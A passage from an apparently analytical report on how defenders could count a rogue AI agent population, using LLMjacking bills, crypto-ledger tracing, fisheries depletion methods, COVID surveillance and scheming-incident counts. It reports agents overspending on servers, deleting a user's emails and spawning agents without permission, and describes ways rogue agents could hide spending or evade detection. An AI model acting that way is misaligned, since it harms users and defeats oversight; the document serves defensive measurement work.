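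Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day if nobody noticed. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put the potential cost at over $100,000 a day, because newer models such as Claude 3 Opus were more expensive. Both figures are estimates of what an attacker could spend, and the bills victims have reported are smaller. MSSP Alert mentions a victim who owed $30,000 after three hours. InfoQ describes a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its servers and ran up $14,000 in a day on Claude models.

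The agency learned of the theft from the charge. In May 2026, an operator learned of an AI agent's spending the same way, though no theft was involved. The operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account and told it to scan DN42, a small network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, then repeated the order several times. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531. People who knew the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

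Both bills were so large that they were noticed within about a day. Rogue agents that spent modestly might go unnoticed for much longer. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could write 5 million tokens a day for about $75. One such agent would have stood out at once on the agency's account. But ten of them, hidden in the account of a company that spends $1 million a month on AI, would add only $22,500 a month, or about 2%. Publicly known cases of LLMjacking probably overrepresent careless thieves.

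Sysdig also tracked over time how many requests attackers made to Bedrock, the AWS service that gives customers access to AI models. For several months it saw hundreds of requests a day. Then 61,000 arrived in three hours on 11 July 2024, and another 15,000 on 24 July. These two bursts made up nearly 90% of the roughly 85,000 requests in the whole period. Requests rose tenfold in July, while the number of IP addresses behind the attacks had only doubled over the first half of the year. Anyone using requests to estimate the number of attackers would have mistaken two busy days for a surge in attackers.

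Almost none of this activity resembled a rogue AI. About 95% of the prompts that Sysdig examined were for role-play. One user appeared to be a student working on a university project about chatbots in Russia, where sanctions restrict access to such services. Defenders who counted stolen keys would therefore mostly count people avoiding payment or access restrictions, and the count could rise or fall with sanctions and model prices.

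The attackers changed their methods during the study in ways that would have distorted a count. Attackers were using Converse, a new AWS method for sending requests, within 30 days of its introduction. Converse requests appear under a different name in the event log, so an analyst who counted only the old kind would have seen an apparent decline in stolen use as attackers switched. Some attackers also turned off the logs that store prompts and replies. The event log still recorded each call and the model used, but not the content, so an analyst could count requests but would struggle to tell a role-play session from an agent planning a break-in.

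Resale makes it even harder to connect keys with users. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign in which criminals found exposed AI servers, checked that they worked and sold access to them through a commercial marketplace. Decoys run by Cohen and Fogel's company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. A rogue agent could be a customer of such a marketplace. The victim's records would then show the reseller's connection, with the agent's requests mixed with those of many other buyers.

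Cryptomining on hijacked machines is an older form of the same theft, but it leaves a different pattern. InfoQ points out that a thief who mines with a stolen cloud key has to start servers, keep them hidden and wait days for the mining to produce currency. A thief who steals access to a model can resell it immediately and needs no servers. Rogue agents that ran their own weights on other people's machines would look more like miners, because they would need many hours of heavy processor use, which gives the owner or the cloud company more time to notice. If the agents rented servers through a stolen account, an alert on every large new server could catch them within minutes, but it would miss agents that only sent requests to a model.

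### Converting dollars into agents

If defenders could add up all the suspicious spending, they could convert it into a ceiling on the number of agents it paid for:

maximum agents = weekly spending / (price per processor-hour × 168 × processors per agent)

Suppose cloud companies find $1 million of unexplained spending in a week, and a processor costs $2 an hour. The money buys 500,000 processor-hours, enough to keep about 2,976 processors running all week. If each agent needed its own processor, at most that many agents could run continuously. Other assumptions give very different limits.

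| Assumption | Most agents that $1 million a week could run |
|---|---|
| One $2 processor each, running continuously | 2,976 |
| One $1 processor each, running continuously | 5,952 |
| One $2 processor each, running six hours a day | 11,905 |
| Eight $2 processors each, running continuously | 372 |
| Sixteen $2 processors each, running continuously | 186 |
| A commercial model at $75 a day each | 1,905 |

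The last row uses Bollinger and colleagues' estimate for a highly active agent, which covers only the tokens the model writes. Providers also charge for the text it reads, so the true ceiling for such agents would be lower. In the other rows, the ceiling would be higher if several agents shared a processor, which they could easily do if each spent much of its time waiting for websites or commands to respond.

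The real number of agents could also be far below the ceiling, because people make expensive mistakes and criminals steal computing power for other purposes. In the DN42 case, a single agent spent $6,531 in about a day. At $48 a day per processor, that spending converts to a ceiling of 136 agents.

The figure of 2,976 limits only the number of agents that the million dollars could pay for, so it would be a bigger mistake to treat it as a limit on the whole population. An agent on a hijacked TV box adds nothing to a cloud bill. An agent that rents a server with money from scams, and pays on time, looks like an ordinary customer, so its spending isn't "unexplained". Other agents may run on stolen keys whose owners haven't noticed the theft. If the $1 million were only a tenth of what the population spent, the ceiling would be about 29,760. Defenders can't set a ceiling without some idea of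 the share of spending they can see.

The ceiling on the number of agents can also rise while spending stays the same. If the price of a processor-hour fell from $2 to $1, the same weekly spending could support twice as many agents. Defenders would do better to record processor-hours than dollars, but they would still miss growth if better software let each processor serve more agents.

### False alarms among millions of accounts

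A model provider has more information than anyone else about what its customers are doing, but it also has a great many customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 10 million accounts and that rogue agents use 1,000 of them. An automatic filter flags 90% of the rogue accounts (its sensitivity, or detection probability) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. This would be an excellent filter. The result is

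- true alarms: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900
- false alarms: 9,999,000 × 0.001 = 9,999

About one alarm in twelve is real. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could flag at most about one in 11,000 legitimate accounts.

The number of alarms is even less useful for tracking changes. If the number of rogue accounts halves to 500, the filter raises 450 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so the total falls by only 4%, from 10,899 to about 10,450. A small change among legitimate customers could hide that fall. If their number grew by 4.5%, or the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.1045%, the total would not fall at all. Random variation alone would not usually hide it, because a count near 10,900 typically varies by only about 100.

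Reviewing a random sample of alarms could solve this problem if reviewers can reliably tell which alarms are real. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 83 real alarms before the fall and about 43 after it, a clear difference. The provider should track the number of confirmed cases in the sample as well as the total number of alarms. However, reviewers may struggle to confirm cases because a rogue agent could use an account that a real person opened, or do work that looks much like a legitimate customer's.

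The filter in this example is also much better than any that researchers have demonstrated. Canale and Soulis argue that every AI agent has a "behavioural twin", an ordinary program that starts the same kinds of processes and makes the same kinds of connections but talks to a service without AI. In their tests, two rules based only on behaviour wrongly flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checks the identity of the remote service, flagged none. This result is encouraging, but they ran only nine harmless workloads on one computer, far too few to tell a false-positive rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. Their detector also had an easier task than a model provider's filter would, because it only had to find AI agents. Every account at a model provider uses AI, and the filter would have to determine which accounts no person controls.

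### Payment figures that keep changing

If rogue agents used cryptocurrency, defenders might not need private billing records to track their finances. Most cryptocurrencies keep a public ledger of every transfer between addresses, which work like account numbers. If defenders knew which addresses belonged to rogue agents, they could add up the agents' income, spending and savings. But the ledger doesn't include owners' names, so analysts have to work out who controls each address, and they often succeed only long after the payment.

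Estimates from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, show the effect clearly. Every year it publishes the total that criminal addresses received in the previous year, and it revises the figure as it identifies more addresses. Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) gives the original and revised estimates for 2023, and Gizmodo reports the revision for 2024.

| Year of the payments | First estimate | Estimate a year later | Increase |
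|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $20.6 billion | $39.6 billion | 92% |
| 2023 | $24.2 billion | $46.1 billion | 90% |
| 2024 | $40.9 billion | $57.2 billion | 40% |

The payments had all happened before Chainalysis made its first estimate, so the increases came from what it learned or decided afterwards. Much of the increase for 2023 came from vendors on Huione, an online marketplace that served money launderers and scammers. Chainalysis also added $8.7 billion to its 2022 figures after a court convicted the former head of the exchange FTX of fraud.

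These revisions can change the direction of a trend. Early in 2024, Chainalysis had a year-old figure of $39.6 billion for criminal income in 2022 and a new figure of $24.2 billion for 2023, an apparent fall of 39%. A year later, the 2023 figure was $46.1 billion, 16% above the 2022 figure. Similarly, income in 2024 first seemed to be 11% lower than in 2023, but was 24% higher after revision. Chainalysis warned both times that the new figure would probably rise. In 2025 it suggested that the 2024 total would pass $51 billion if it grew by 25%, the recent average, but the revised figure was $6 billion higher than that.

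If defenders tracked a rogue population's payments in this way, the latest period would nearly always look like the start of a decline. They could reduce the problem by comparing estimates of the same age. From 2022 to 2023, the first estimates rose by 17% and the year-old estimates by 16%, so the comparison would have worked well. It would have worked less well the next year, when the first estimates rose by 69% and the year-old ones by 24%. One likely reason is that Chainalysis had changed its method and begun to include some addresses that it only suspected of being criminal. This comparison works only if analysts keep finding addresses at the same rate and counting them by the same rules.

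Other companies' estimates change in similar ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* reports that TRM Labs, another tracing company, raised its estimate for 2023 from $34.8 billion to over $58 billion. *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* attributes the jump in 2025 partly to better identification of addresses and partly to new sanctions. Both TRM Labs and Chainalysis had public ledgers to work from, but they disagreed about whether criminal income was rising or falling before that jump. TRM Labs found three years of decline, while Chainalysis's year-old estimates rose in both 2023 and 2024.

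Tracing rogue agents would probably be harder. Chainalysis uses court cases, sanctions lists and known victims to help label addresses, but nobody has a confirmed address of a rogue AI population. Chainalysis also leaves out Monero, a currency designed to hide transfers, and generally leaves out crimes such as ordinary drug dealing, because the payments look legitimate on the ledger. An agent paid for honest-looking freelance work would be equally hard to spot. A specialist in open-source intelligence warned Bollinger and colleagues that analysts might overestimate what the ledger can reveal about a particular agent.

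Even a complete record of the population's income would not show its size. In 2024, ransomware gangs, which lock or steal victims' data and demand money, received 35% less than in 2023, yet their websites listed more victims than in any earlier year. Some of those listings were false or repeated, but Chainalysis thinks the gangs probably attacked more organisations and fewer of them paid. A rogue population could also lose income while it grew, particularly if it moved from rented servers to hijacked machines.

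Payment data may be more useful for assessing a population's health, because a public ledger shows savings as well as income. Chainalysis found that ransomware gangs were leaving large sums in their wallets, apparently because they feared that police would catch them cashing out. If defenders identified a rogue population's wallets, they could estimate how many weeks of computing it could still afford. A population with $500,000 and 200 agents, each using one processor rented at $2 an hour, or $336 a week, could run for about seven weeks without income. Defenders might also be able to shorten that time, because companies that issue stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money) can freeze coins at addresses linked to crime.

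## What takedown counts can and cannot show

A takedown is an action that removes units or the servers, accounts or credentials they run on. Defenders could record the date and result of each takedown themselves, whereas banks, cloud companies and network operators hold most of the records described so far and may not share them. A monthly count of removals would therefore be the easiest series to compile. It could also contain fewer false positives than a scan, because investigators who seize a server can examine what was running on it.

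A takedown count depends on how defenders work as well as on how many agents there are. Suppose defenders removed 100 agents in May and 200 in June. The population may have doubled, but defenders may also have worked twice as many hours or begun using a tool that finds agents twice as fast. A single operation could also explain the whole increase, for example if someone revoked a stolen key that 100 agents shared. The population could even have shrunk between May and June while takedowns doubled.

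Copenhagen's rat-catching records have this problem. *London's Pulse*, the Wellcome Library's collection of reports by London's medical officers, describes how Copenhagen began organised rat-catching in 1907 and counted the catch every quarter. Hunters earned eight øre per rat until June 1909 and ten øre for the next decade. They caught the most rats in the first fifteen months and somewhat fewer afterwards. There may have been fewer rats, or fewer people may have hunted them. The higher payment may also have attracted more hunters and so hidden a larger fall in the number of rats. Separating these explanations would require knowing how much time the hunters spent.

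### What to write down

To avoid the same problem, defenders would need at least five facts about each takedown.

| Fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Date of the removal | The paperwork may arrive weeks later |
| Number of units removed | Many agents can share one key, and one agent can run on many devices |
| Method | A new tool or one large operation can look like growth |
| Hours spent | More searching produces more removals |
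| Whether anyone confirmed the removal | The agent may have restarted somewhere else |

When defenders measure how many units they find per hour of searching, the hours must include searches that found nothing. Suppose defenders make 100 searches of ten hours each and find 50 units, never more than one per search. A year later, they make 100 more and find five. The rate has fallen tenfold, from one unit per 20 hours to one per 200. But if they record only the successful searches, they will calculate a rate of one unit per ten hours in both years and miss the drop.

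If an agent counted as removed turns up on another server, defenders should subtract it from the takedown count. Otherwise they will count one agent as both a loss and a new arrival.

### Dividing by effort

Fisheries scientists often have to estimate how many fish are in the sea from the number that boats bring back. They usually start with catch per unit effort, which is the number removed divided by the effort spent. Maunder and Punt (2004) set out the assumption behind it, which in terms of rogue agents is

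removals = catchability × effort × units

Catchability is the fraction of the population that one unit of effort removes. If it stays constant, removals per hour rise and fall in proportion to the population. If defenders removed 100 units in 500 hours of work in May and 200 units in 1,000 hours in June, they removed 0.2 units per hour in both months, so they can't use the doubling in takedowns to judge whether the population grew.

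Catchability may not stay constant, though. *CPUE and LPUE as relative abundance indices*, from the manual of the international commission for Atlantic tuna (ICCAT), warns that the relationship between catch rate and abundance rests on strong assumptions. Even a change in who does the work can shift the catch rate when abundance stays the same. Maunder and Punt illustrate this with two hypothetical fishers of unequal skill, one of whom goes from 80% of the total effort to 20% over ten years. The same could happen to defenders. If one team removes 10 units per 100 hours and another removes 2, and the better team's share of the hours falls from 80% to 20%, the combined rate drops from 8.4 to 3.6 with no change in the population.

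Analysts can correct for this by comparing each team only with itself, if the records identify the team. *Catch per unit effort modelling for stock assessment* (Hoyle, 2024) gives advice on 16 areas, including misreporting and the choice of explanatory variables. It adds that the most influential result of this modelling is often a better understanding of the population and the fishery.

### Estimating a total from falling catches

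Catch per unit effort gives only a relative measure. To estimate the actual number of units, defenders could use the Leslie-DeLury depletion method, which Leslie and Davis introduced in 1939 in a paper on counting rats and DeLury developed in 1947. The idea is that if nothing replaces the animals you remove, there are fewer left to catch each time, and the speed of the decline shows how many there were at the start. Rago (2020), in *On the Potential Use of the Leslie Davis Depletion Model*, writes the relationship as a straight line, which amounts to

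removals per unit of effort = catchability × (starting units − units already removed)

As a hypothetical example, suppose defenders carry out three rounds of takedowns with equal effort.

| Round | Units already removed | Units removed in this round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 160 |
| 3 | 360 | 128 |

Three rounds of takedowns removed 200, 160 and 128 units. The number removed fell by 40 after the first round and by 32 after the second. Each drop is 20% of the previous round's removals, so each round removes 20% of the population. If the first 200 units were 20% of the total, there were 1,000 at the start, and 512 remain after the third round.

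RDocumentation's *DeLury's Method for Population Size Estimation*, a manual page for statistical software, lists several conditions under which the method works. The population must be closed, meaning that nothing enters it and nothing leaves except through the recorded removals. Catchability must stay constant and be the same for every individual. Units of effort mustn't compete with one another, as they would if two teams chased the same server at the same time.

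Defenders also need to remove enough units for later catches to fall clearly. If there were 1,000 units and each round removed only 1% of those remaining, defenders would expect to catch 10, 9.9 and 9.8 in the first three rounds. A count of ten typically varies by about three by chance, which would hide such a small decline.

### What happens when agents replace their losses

A rogue AI population can add units, so it isn't closed. Suppose there are again 1,000 units and each round removes 20%, but the population replaces half its losses before the next round.

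| Round | Units at the start | Removed | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 900 | 180 | 90 |
| 3 | 810 | 162 | 81 |

Defenders see only that they removed 200, 180 and then 162 units. Each count is now just 10% lower than the one before, so the method gives a removal rate of 10% and a starting population of 2,000, which is twice the true number. Defenders would believe that 1,458 units remained when there were 729.

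In this simple model, the estimate equals the true number, 1,000, divided by the share of losses that the population fails to replace. If the population replaces 90% of its losses, the estimate is 10,000. If it replaces all of them, defenders remove 200 units every round, so the line is flat and gives no estimate. If it adds 120 units for every 100 it loses, the line slopes upwards and the estimate is minus 5,000. Unrecorded losses make the estimate too low. If 100 units also ran out of money after the first round of 200 takedowns, and later rounds followed the same pattern, the estimate would be about 667.

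Defenders could make these errors even with a good statistical fit, as in the half-replacement example, where the removals lie on a perfectly straight line. Rago quotes the statistician Seber's warning that a straight line can still appear when animals are dying or migrating.

One way to reduce the error is to count the additions and subtract them from the number of units already removed. In the example, the net removals before each round would be 0, 100 and 190, and the method would correctly give 1,000. But this requires a separate source of data on new units. The Torpig sinkhole provided this data because newly infected machines identified themselves, which AI agents might not do.

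Defenders could also finish the rounds before the population has time to recover. Suppose the population adds 16% a day, as in the earlier comparison with Mirai. If its true size is 1,000, rounds a day apart would give an estimate of about 2,800, while rounds three hours apart would give about 1,090. However, defenders would have to find and remove a fifth of the population every three hours, which would probably take a large coordinated operation.

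### An easy fishery and a hard one

The depletion method works best on animals that stay in one place. *Depletion model analysis for North Pacific armorhead* (Pons, Amoroso and Sawada, 2025) applies it to a fish that gathers on seamounts, which are underwater mountains. The paper uses trawl catches from four seamounts between 2010 and 2024. In most cases, the catch per hour fell as the season went on. The paper estimates that boats usually removed between half and all of the available fish each season, and that the amount of fish at the start of the season had fallen sharply since the early 2010s.

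Even here, some estimates implied that boats had caught more than 100% of the fish, which is impossible. Pons and colleagues attribute this to noisy data and to catches made before the start of each line. They began each line at the year's highest catch rate, and they excluded five of the 60 combinations of seamount and year because the peak came at the end of the season. They treated another as uninformative because its line sloped upwards. Starting at the peak is understandable, but it makes a decline more likely to appear by chance. Defenders who began their analysis at a record month of takedowns would have the same problem.

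Rago tested the method on a fished squid population off the northeastern United States, which resembles a rogue AI population more closely. The fishing season lasts about six months, nearly as long as a squid's life, so young squid join the population while boats are fishing. Squid also migrate in and out of the area. Rago judged the results statistically acceptable in 4 of 19 years and marginal in 2. For 7 of the years, at least one version of the calculation gave a negative number of squid.

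The estimate could also depend heavily on how effort was measured. For 1999, Rago estimated 161 million squid when he measured effort in trips, 232 million in days away from port, and 1.9 billion in days spent fishing. The fit was poor in all three cases. In 1998, one of the years with a good fit, the three estimates lay between 395 and 474 million. Defenders could similarly compare estimates based on staff hours, number of searches and computing time. They would have good reason to discard an estimate that changed widely with the measure used, though one that stayed about the same could still be wrong.

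### Northern cod and hyperstability

Removals per hour can also stay high while a population collapses. Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability. The best-known case may be the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, a fishery Canada closed in 1992 after the stock collapsed.

*Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* reports what research boats caught when they sampled the area with nets. Between 1981 and 1992, the share of hauls with less than 100 kilograms of fish rose from 76% to 97%, and the share with 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22% to 2%. But the share with more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5% until 1992, then fell to zero. The paper suggests that cod from the thinning areas kept replenishing a small number of dense groups. A fishing boat that could find those groups would still have caught plenty of fish.

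Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000) argue in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* that cod moved south in the early 1990s, where densities reached four times their 1980s level. Catch rates and scientific survey results in the south both rose while the whole stock declined. If the paper is right, an independent survey would also have misled anyone who looked only in the south. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* finds no such shift and identifies overfishing as the only significant cause of the collapse. On either account, local catch rates could be high while the stock shrank.

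Better equipment may have contributed to the problem. Pinhorn's *Catchability in Some of the Major Groundfish Fisheries* found that catchability off eastern Canada rose in the mid-1970s as fishing technology improved.

It is less clear how much reliance on catch rate data contributed to the collapse of northern cod. *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) argues that overly optimistic stock assessments can lead governments to set catch limits too high. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?* cautions that researchers have not checked every supposed lesson of the collapse against the available data.

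Hyperstability is not peculiar to this stock. Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001), in *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?*, compared 297 series of catch rates with independent estimates from research surveys. They fitted a curve of the form

catch rate = constant × abundance^b

Catch rates are proportional to abundance if b is 1, but fall more slowly than the population if b is below 1, a pattern called hyperstability. Harley and colleagues examined three groups of fish and found an average b between 0.64 and 0.75. Cod showed the least hyperstability, yet 76% of the estimated distribution of its b was below 1. In their simulations, the method overstated b by about 10%, so hyperstability was probably somewhat stronger than these estimates indicate.

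With b in this range, the catch rate would fall by 36% to 41% if the population fell by half, and by 77% to 82% if the population fell by 90%. Hyperstability of this strength would make defenders underestimate a decline, but they would still see one if the data were precise enough. Fisheries data often aren't that precise. Even the most precise catch rates in the study, those for flatfish, had a typical error of about 42%. Nobody has measured b for takedowns of AI agents.

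Three decades after northern cod collapsed, people still disagree about how well the stock has recovered. In 2026, Fisheries and Oceans Canada put the probability that it was in the "Healthy Zone" at 70%. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* argues that this largely reflects new benchmarks, including a lower threshold for classing the stock as critically depleted, rather than a meaningful increase in fish. Defenders could create a similar dispute if, partway through a series of counts, they changed what they count as one rogue AI or how many they consider dangerous.

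### Searching familiar hosts

Defenders would naturally search where they had found agents before. This could hide a decline in the population or exaggerate it, depending on how the remaining agents moved.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 agents rent servers from a cheap hosting company with lax identity checks. Every month, defenders remove half the agents there, and others move in from elsewhere to replace them. If the population adds no new agents, defenders will remove 100 a month for nine months while the total falls from 1,000 to 100. The monthly count won't drop until the tenth month, when it falls to 50. A population that stayed at 1,000 by replacing all its losses would have produced the same counts for the first nine months.

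Now suppose that no agents move into the hosting company. Defenders remove 100 agents in the first month, 50 in the second and 25 in the third. The catch has fallen by 75%, but the total population was only 15% smaller at the start of the third month than at the start of the first. This is hyperdepletion, the reverse of hyperstability. The depletion method would estimate that there were 200 agents at the start, which is correct for the hosting company but misses the 800 elsewhere. A similar error could occur if defenders removed the most conspicuous agents first.

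Agents might keep returning to a familiar host if it was unusually cheap, or if copies of the same model tended to choose the same company. They might also gather to coordinate. *The illusion of plenty* (Erisman, Allen and colleagues, 2011) found that hyperstability, where catch rates stay high as a population shrinks, hid the collapse of two Californian bass fisheries in which people caught fish at their spawning grounds. Defenders who searched a message board used by many rogue agents could likewise keep finding them even when few remained. But if agents left notes warning their successors to avoid a host where others had disappeared, the same population could switch to hyperdepletion, where takedowns fall faster than the population does. Defenders would then see a sudden collapse in takedowns caused more by the warning than by their own success.

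A shortage of staff could also keep takedown counts steady. If a team can process only 20 cases a week, it will remove 20 agents whether it has 100 leads or 1,000. Fishing lines have a similar limit, because a hook that has caught one fish can't catch another. Kuriyama, Branch and colleagues included this limit in simulations of hook-and-line surveys, and found that catch rates fell more slowly than the population in every scenario. The effect was strongest when fish lived in dense patches, with errors roughly three to five times as large as when they were spread more evenly.

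Defenders could check for these problems by recording where they searched as well as for how long. Salthaug and Aanes (2003), in *Catchability and the spatial distribution of fishing vessels*, point out that the same stock can produce high catch rates when boats find patches of fish and low ones when they fish more randomly. Defenders could spend, say, a tenth of their hours searching hosts chosen at random, and record those results separately. If takedowns at familiar hosts stayed level while defenders found fewer agents in the random searches, the population would probably be shrinking. The agents would probably have moved if familiar hosts emptied while defenders found as many in the random searches as before. But defenders would find few agents by random search in a small population, so it could take them a long time to tell the difference, and the searches would not cover hosts they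 could not inspect.

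## When the effort to detect changes over time

Dividing takedowns by hours of searching corrects for changes in how long defenders search, but not for changes in how well they search. A team may buy a better detector, a cloud company may start sharing its logs, or news stories may prompt more people to report odd behaviour by AI agents. Each raises the chance that somebody notices a given agent, so sightings rise even if the number of agents stays the same.

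### How true growth and detection combine

Once analysts have removed the false positives, the expected number of sightings is the number of units times the detection probability. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so for any two months

ln(S₂/S₁) = ln(N₂/N₁) + ln(p₂/p₁)

S is the number of sightings, N the number of units and p the detection probability. The left side is the growth defenders observe. The right side contains the true growth of the population and the growth in detection probability.

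Suppose a population shrinks by 10% a month while better tools raise the detection probability by 25% a month. Sightings then rise by 12.5% a month, because 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125. If the population starts at 1,000 and defenders detect 2% of it in the first month, they will record 20 sightings that month. A year later, they will record about 82, although only 282 agents remain.

Defenders who saw only the 12.5% rise could explain it in many ways.

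| Monthly change in units | Monthly change in detection probability | Monthly change in sightings |
|---|---|---|
| +25% | −10% | +12.5% |
| +12.5% | None | +12.5% |
| None | +12.5% | +12.5% |
| −10% | +25% | +12.5% |

Statisticians call this an identification problem. Larger counts would reduce the random error in the 12.5%, but they would not help defenders choose between the rows. For that, defenders need separate information about detection.

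If the probability of detection stays constant, it doesn't bias the estimated trend, and its size affects only how precise the estimate is. If a population falls from 1,000 to 900, defenders who notice 2% of it expect 20 sightings and then 18, while defenders who notice 20% expect 200 and then 180. Both groups would calculate a 10% fall, but the first would need many more months of data to distinguish that fall from chance.

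Drift can also mislead defenders for only a limited time, because a probability can't exceed 100%. A detection probability that starts at 2% and rises by 25% a month would reach that limit in under 18 months. If defenders were confident that it had always stayed between 2% and 20%, drift could account for at most a tenfold change in sightings. Spread over one year, that is an error of up to 21% a month in the growth rate, but over three years it is less than 7%. Long series therefore give more reliable estimates of average growth than short ones. A long series would help little, however, if Zhou and Freeman are right that a population of small models could double in days.

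### COVID-19 cases and the random survey

England had two measures of its COVID-19 epidemic, and only one depended on who chose to take a test. The government's online dashboard counted people who had reported a positive result. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) swabbed a representative sample of more than 150,000 people in private households, whether or not they thought they were ill, as The Independent's *Hundreds of thousands of Covid-19 cases still being missed from official figures* explains.

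The two measures diverged quickly in early 2022. According to The Independent, the ONS estimate was 3.5 times the dashboard average at the end of January and five times the average by mid-February. That change in the ratio means the dashboard count would have fallen by 30% even if the ONS estimate had stayed the same.

Several changes affected the dashboard at about the same time. *Omicron SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England during February 2022* mentions periods when demand for tests exceeded supply, and a new rule that people who tested positive at home no longer needed a laboratory test to confirm the result. From 31 January, the official count also included reinfections. Including them should have raised the dashboard figures relative to the survey, but the gap between the two widened.

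Later in February, the government announced that it would stop encouraging school staff and students to test twice a week, end routine contact tracing and, from 1 April, end universal free testing. The Independent expected these changes to make the daily count steadily less representative. In comments published later that year by the Science Media Centre, the statistician Kevin McConway called the ONS survey "really the only reliable source we have" for trends in infection.

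A second random survey, REACT-1, tested between 95,000 and 175,000 people in each of 19 rounds from May 2020 to March 2022. Eales, Haw and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios over 23 months*, compared its results with the official case counts to estimate how the detection probability, the share of infections that mass testing found, changed over that period. The last column below shows how much the case count would have changed from one period to the next if the number of infections had stayed the same.

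| Period | Share of infections found | Change in cases from detection alone |
|---|---|---|
| May to early December 2020 | 28.3% | |
| Late December 2020 to July 2021 | 57.6% | +104% |
| September 2021 to March 2022 | 33.8% | −41% |

Policy caused some of the drift. When England opened testing to the wider community in July 2020, the share of infections detected rose from about 20% to about 30%. A shortage of home tests may partly explain the sharp fall after December 2021. Detection also rose in mid-2021, just after the Delta variant had replaced Alpha. Eales and colleagues suggest that Delta may have caused symptoms more often, leading more infected people to get tested. A rogue AI population could likewise become easier or harder to detect if its units switched to a different model, even if defenders changed nothing.

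To convert positive swabs into infections, Eales and colleagues assumed that people test positive for 14 days on average and that a swab detects 79% of infections. If either figure was wrong by a constant factor, their estimates of detection are consistently too high or too low, but the trend is still right. If the figures changed as new variants spread or people got vaccinated, which the researchers think likely, the trend is also somewhat wrong.

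### The Loss of Control Observatory

Nobody has surveyed a random sample of AI agents. The Loss of Control Observatory produces one of the few regular counts of misbehaving AI in everyday use. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's users or developers did not intend, and for related behaviour, such as ignoring an order to stop. They searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI together with words for misbehaviour or alarm, and that contained an image or a link to a chat. The search returned 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest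 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. Only 895 scored at least 5, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase that was far too large to be chance. To check whether people were simply posting more, they compared the increase with two other counts from X.

| What they counted | First month | Last month | Increase |
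|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

Incidents per screened post rose 2.94-fold, and incidents per negative post rose 3.51-fold, so a general rise in posting can't explain most of the increase in incidents. Dividing by screened posts may even understate any real growth, because some of those posts were about genuine incidents.

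The researchers did not adjust for how much people used AI agents, because they had no data on it. Use probably grew a lot during those five months, as companies released several models designed to work as agents and the open-source agent software OpenClaw appeared. If the number of agent sessions doubled, and the share of incidents that somebody posted with convincing evidence rose by 47%, incidents per screened post would rise 2.94-fold even if agents misbehaved no more often per session. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider deployment, heavier use or changes in reporting could explain their result.

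Whether to adjust for growth in use depends on the question. An analyst who wants to know whether models have become more inclined to scheme needs the number of incidents per session. Growth in use should be left in when estimating how many incidents occur, because twice as many sessions with the same rate of misbehaviour means twice as many incidents. A change in reporting distorts both measures.

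The Observatory used the same screening procedure and scoring model for the whole period, so its own effort was steady. The drift is more likely to come from the people who post. Eastern Eye (2026) points out that an incident enters the database only if somebody notices it, recognises its importance and reports it publicly. The probability of detection is the product of the chances of these three steps, so if each rose by 20%, the count would rise by 73%. One case, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 high-scoring posts. The Observatory merged these posts into one incident, but that doesn't remove the effect of a famous case on other people's willingness to post their own.

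Better evidence could also raise the count. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that qualified. If users started posting fuller screenshots, cases that would once have scored 4 would qualify.

Later figures suggest that the series does not rise steadily. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents for July 2026, nearly double the figure for June, so June must have been well below the 319 incidents in the month to 12 March. Agents may have misbehaved less in June, or users may have grown bored of posting about it, but it isn't possible to tell which from the totals alone.

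None of these incidents is evidence of a rogue AI population. In a few, agents started other agents without permission. For example, an agent named JARVIS deployed a second agent, VISION, to help with its workload. Bollinger and colleagues include transcripts from users among their three highest priorities for detecting loss of control, and rate them as highly feasible to collect. These transcripts may be less useful for counting a rogue population, because an agent that nobody controls has no user to take a screenshot.

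### Reports that arrive late

Reporting delay, the time between an event and its appearance in the data, can produce a false decline even when defenders eventually find the same share of units every month. Suppose they eventually learn of 100 events from each month: 40 by the end of that month, 70 a month later, 90 after two months and all 100 after three. At the end of August, they would have recorded 100 events for May, 90 for June, 70 for July and 40 for August.

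| Month of the event | Reports received by the end of August | Reports eventually received |
|---|---|---|
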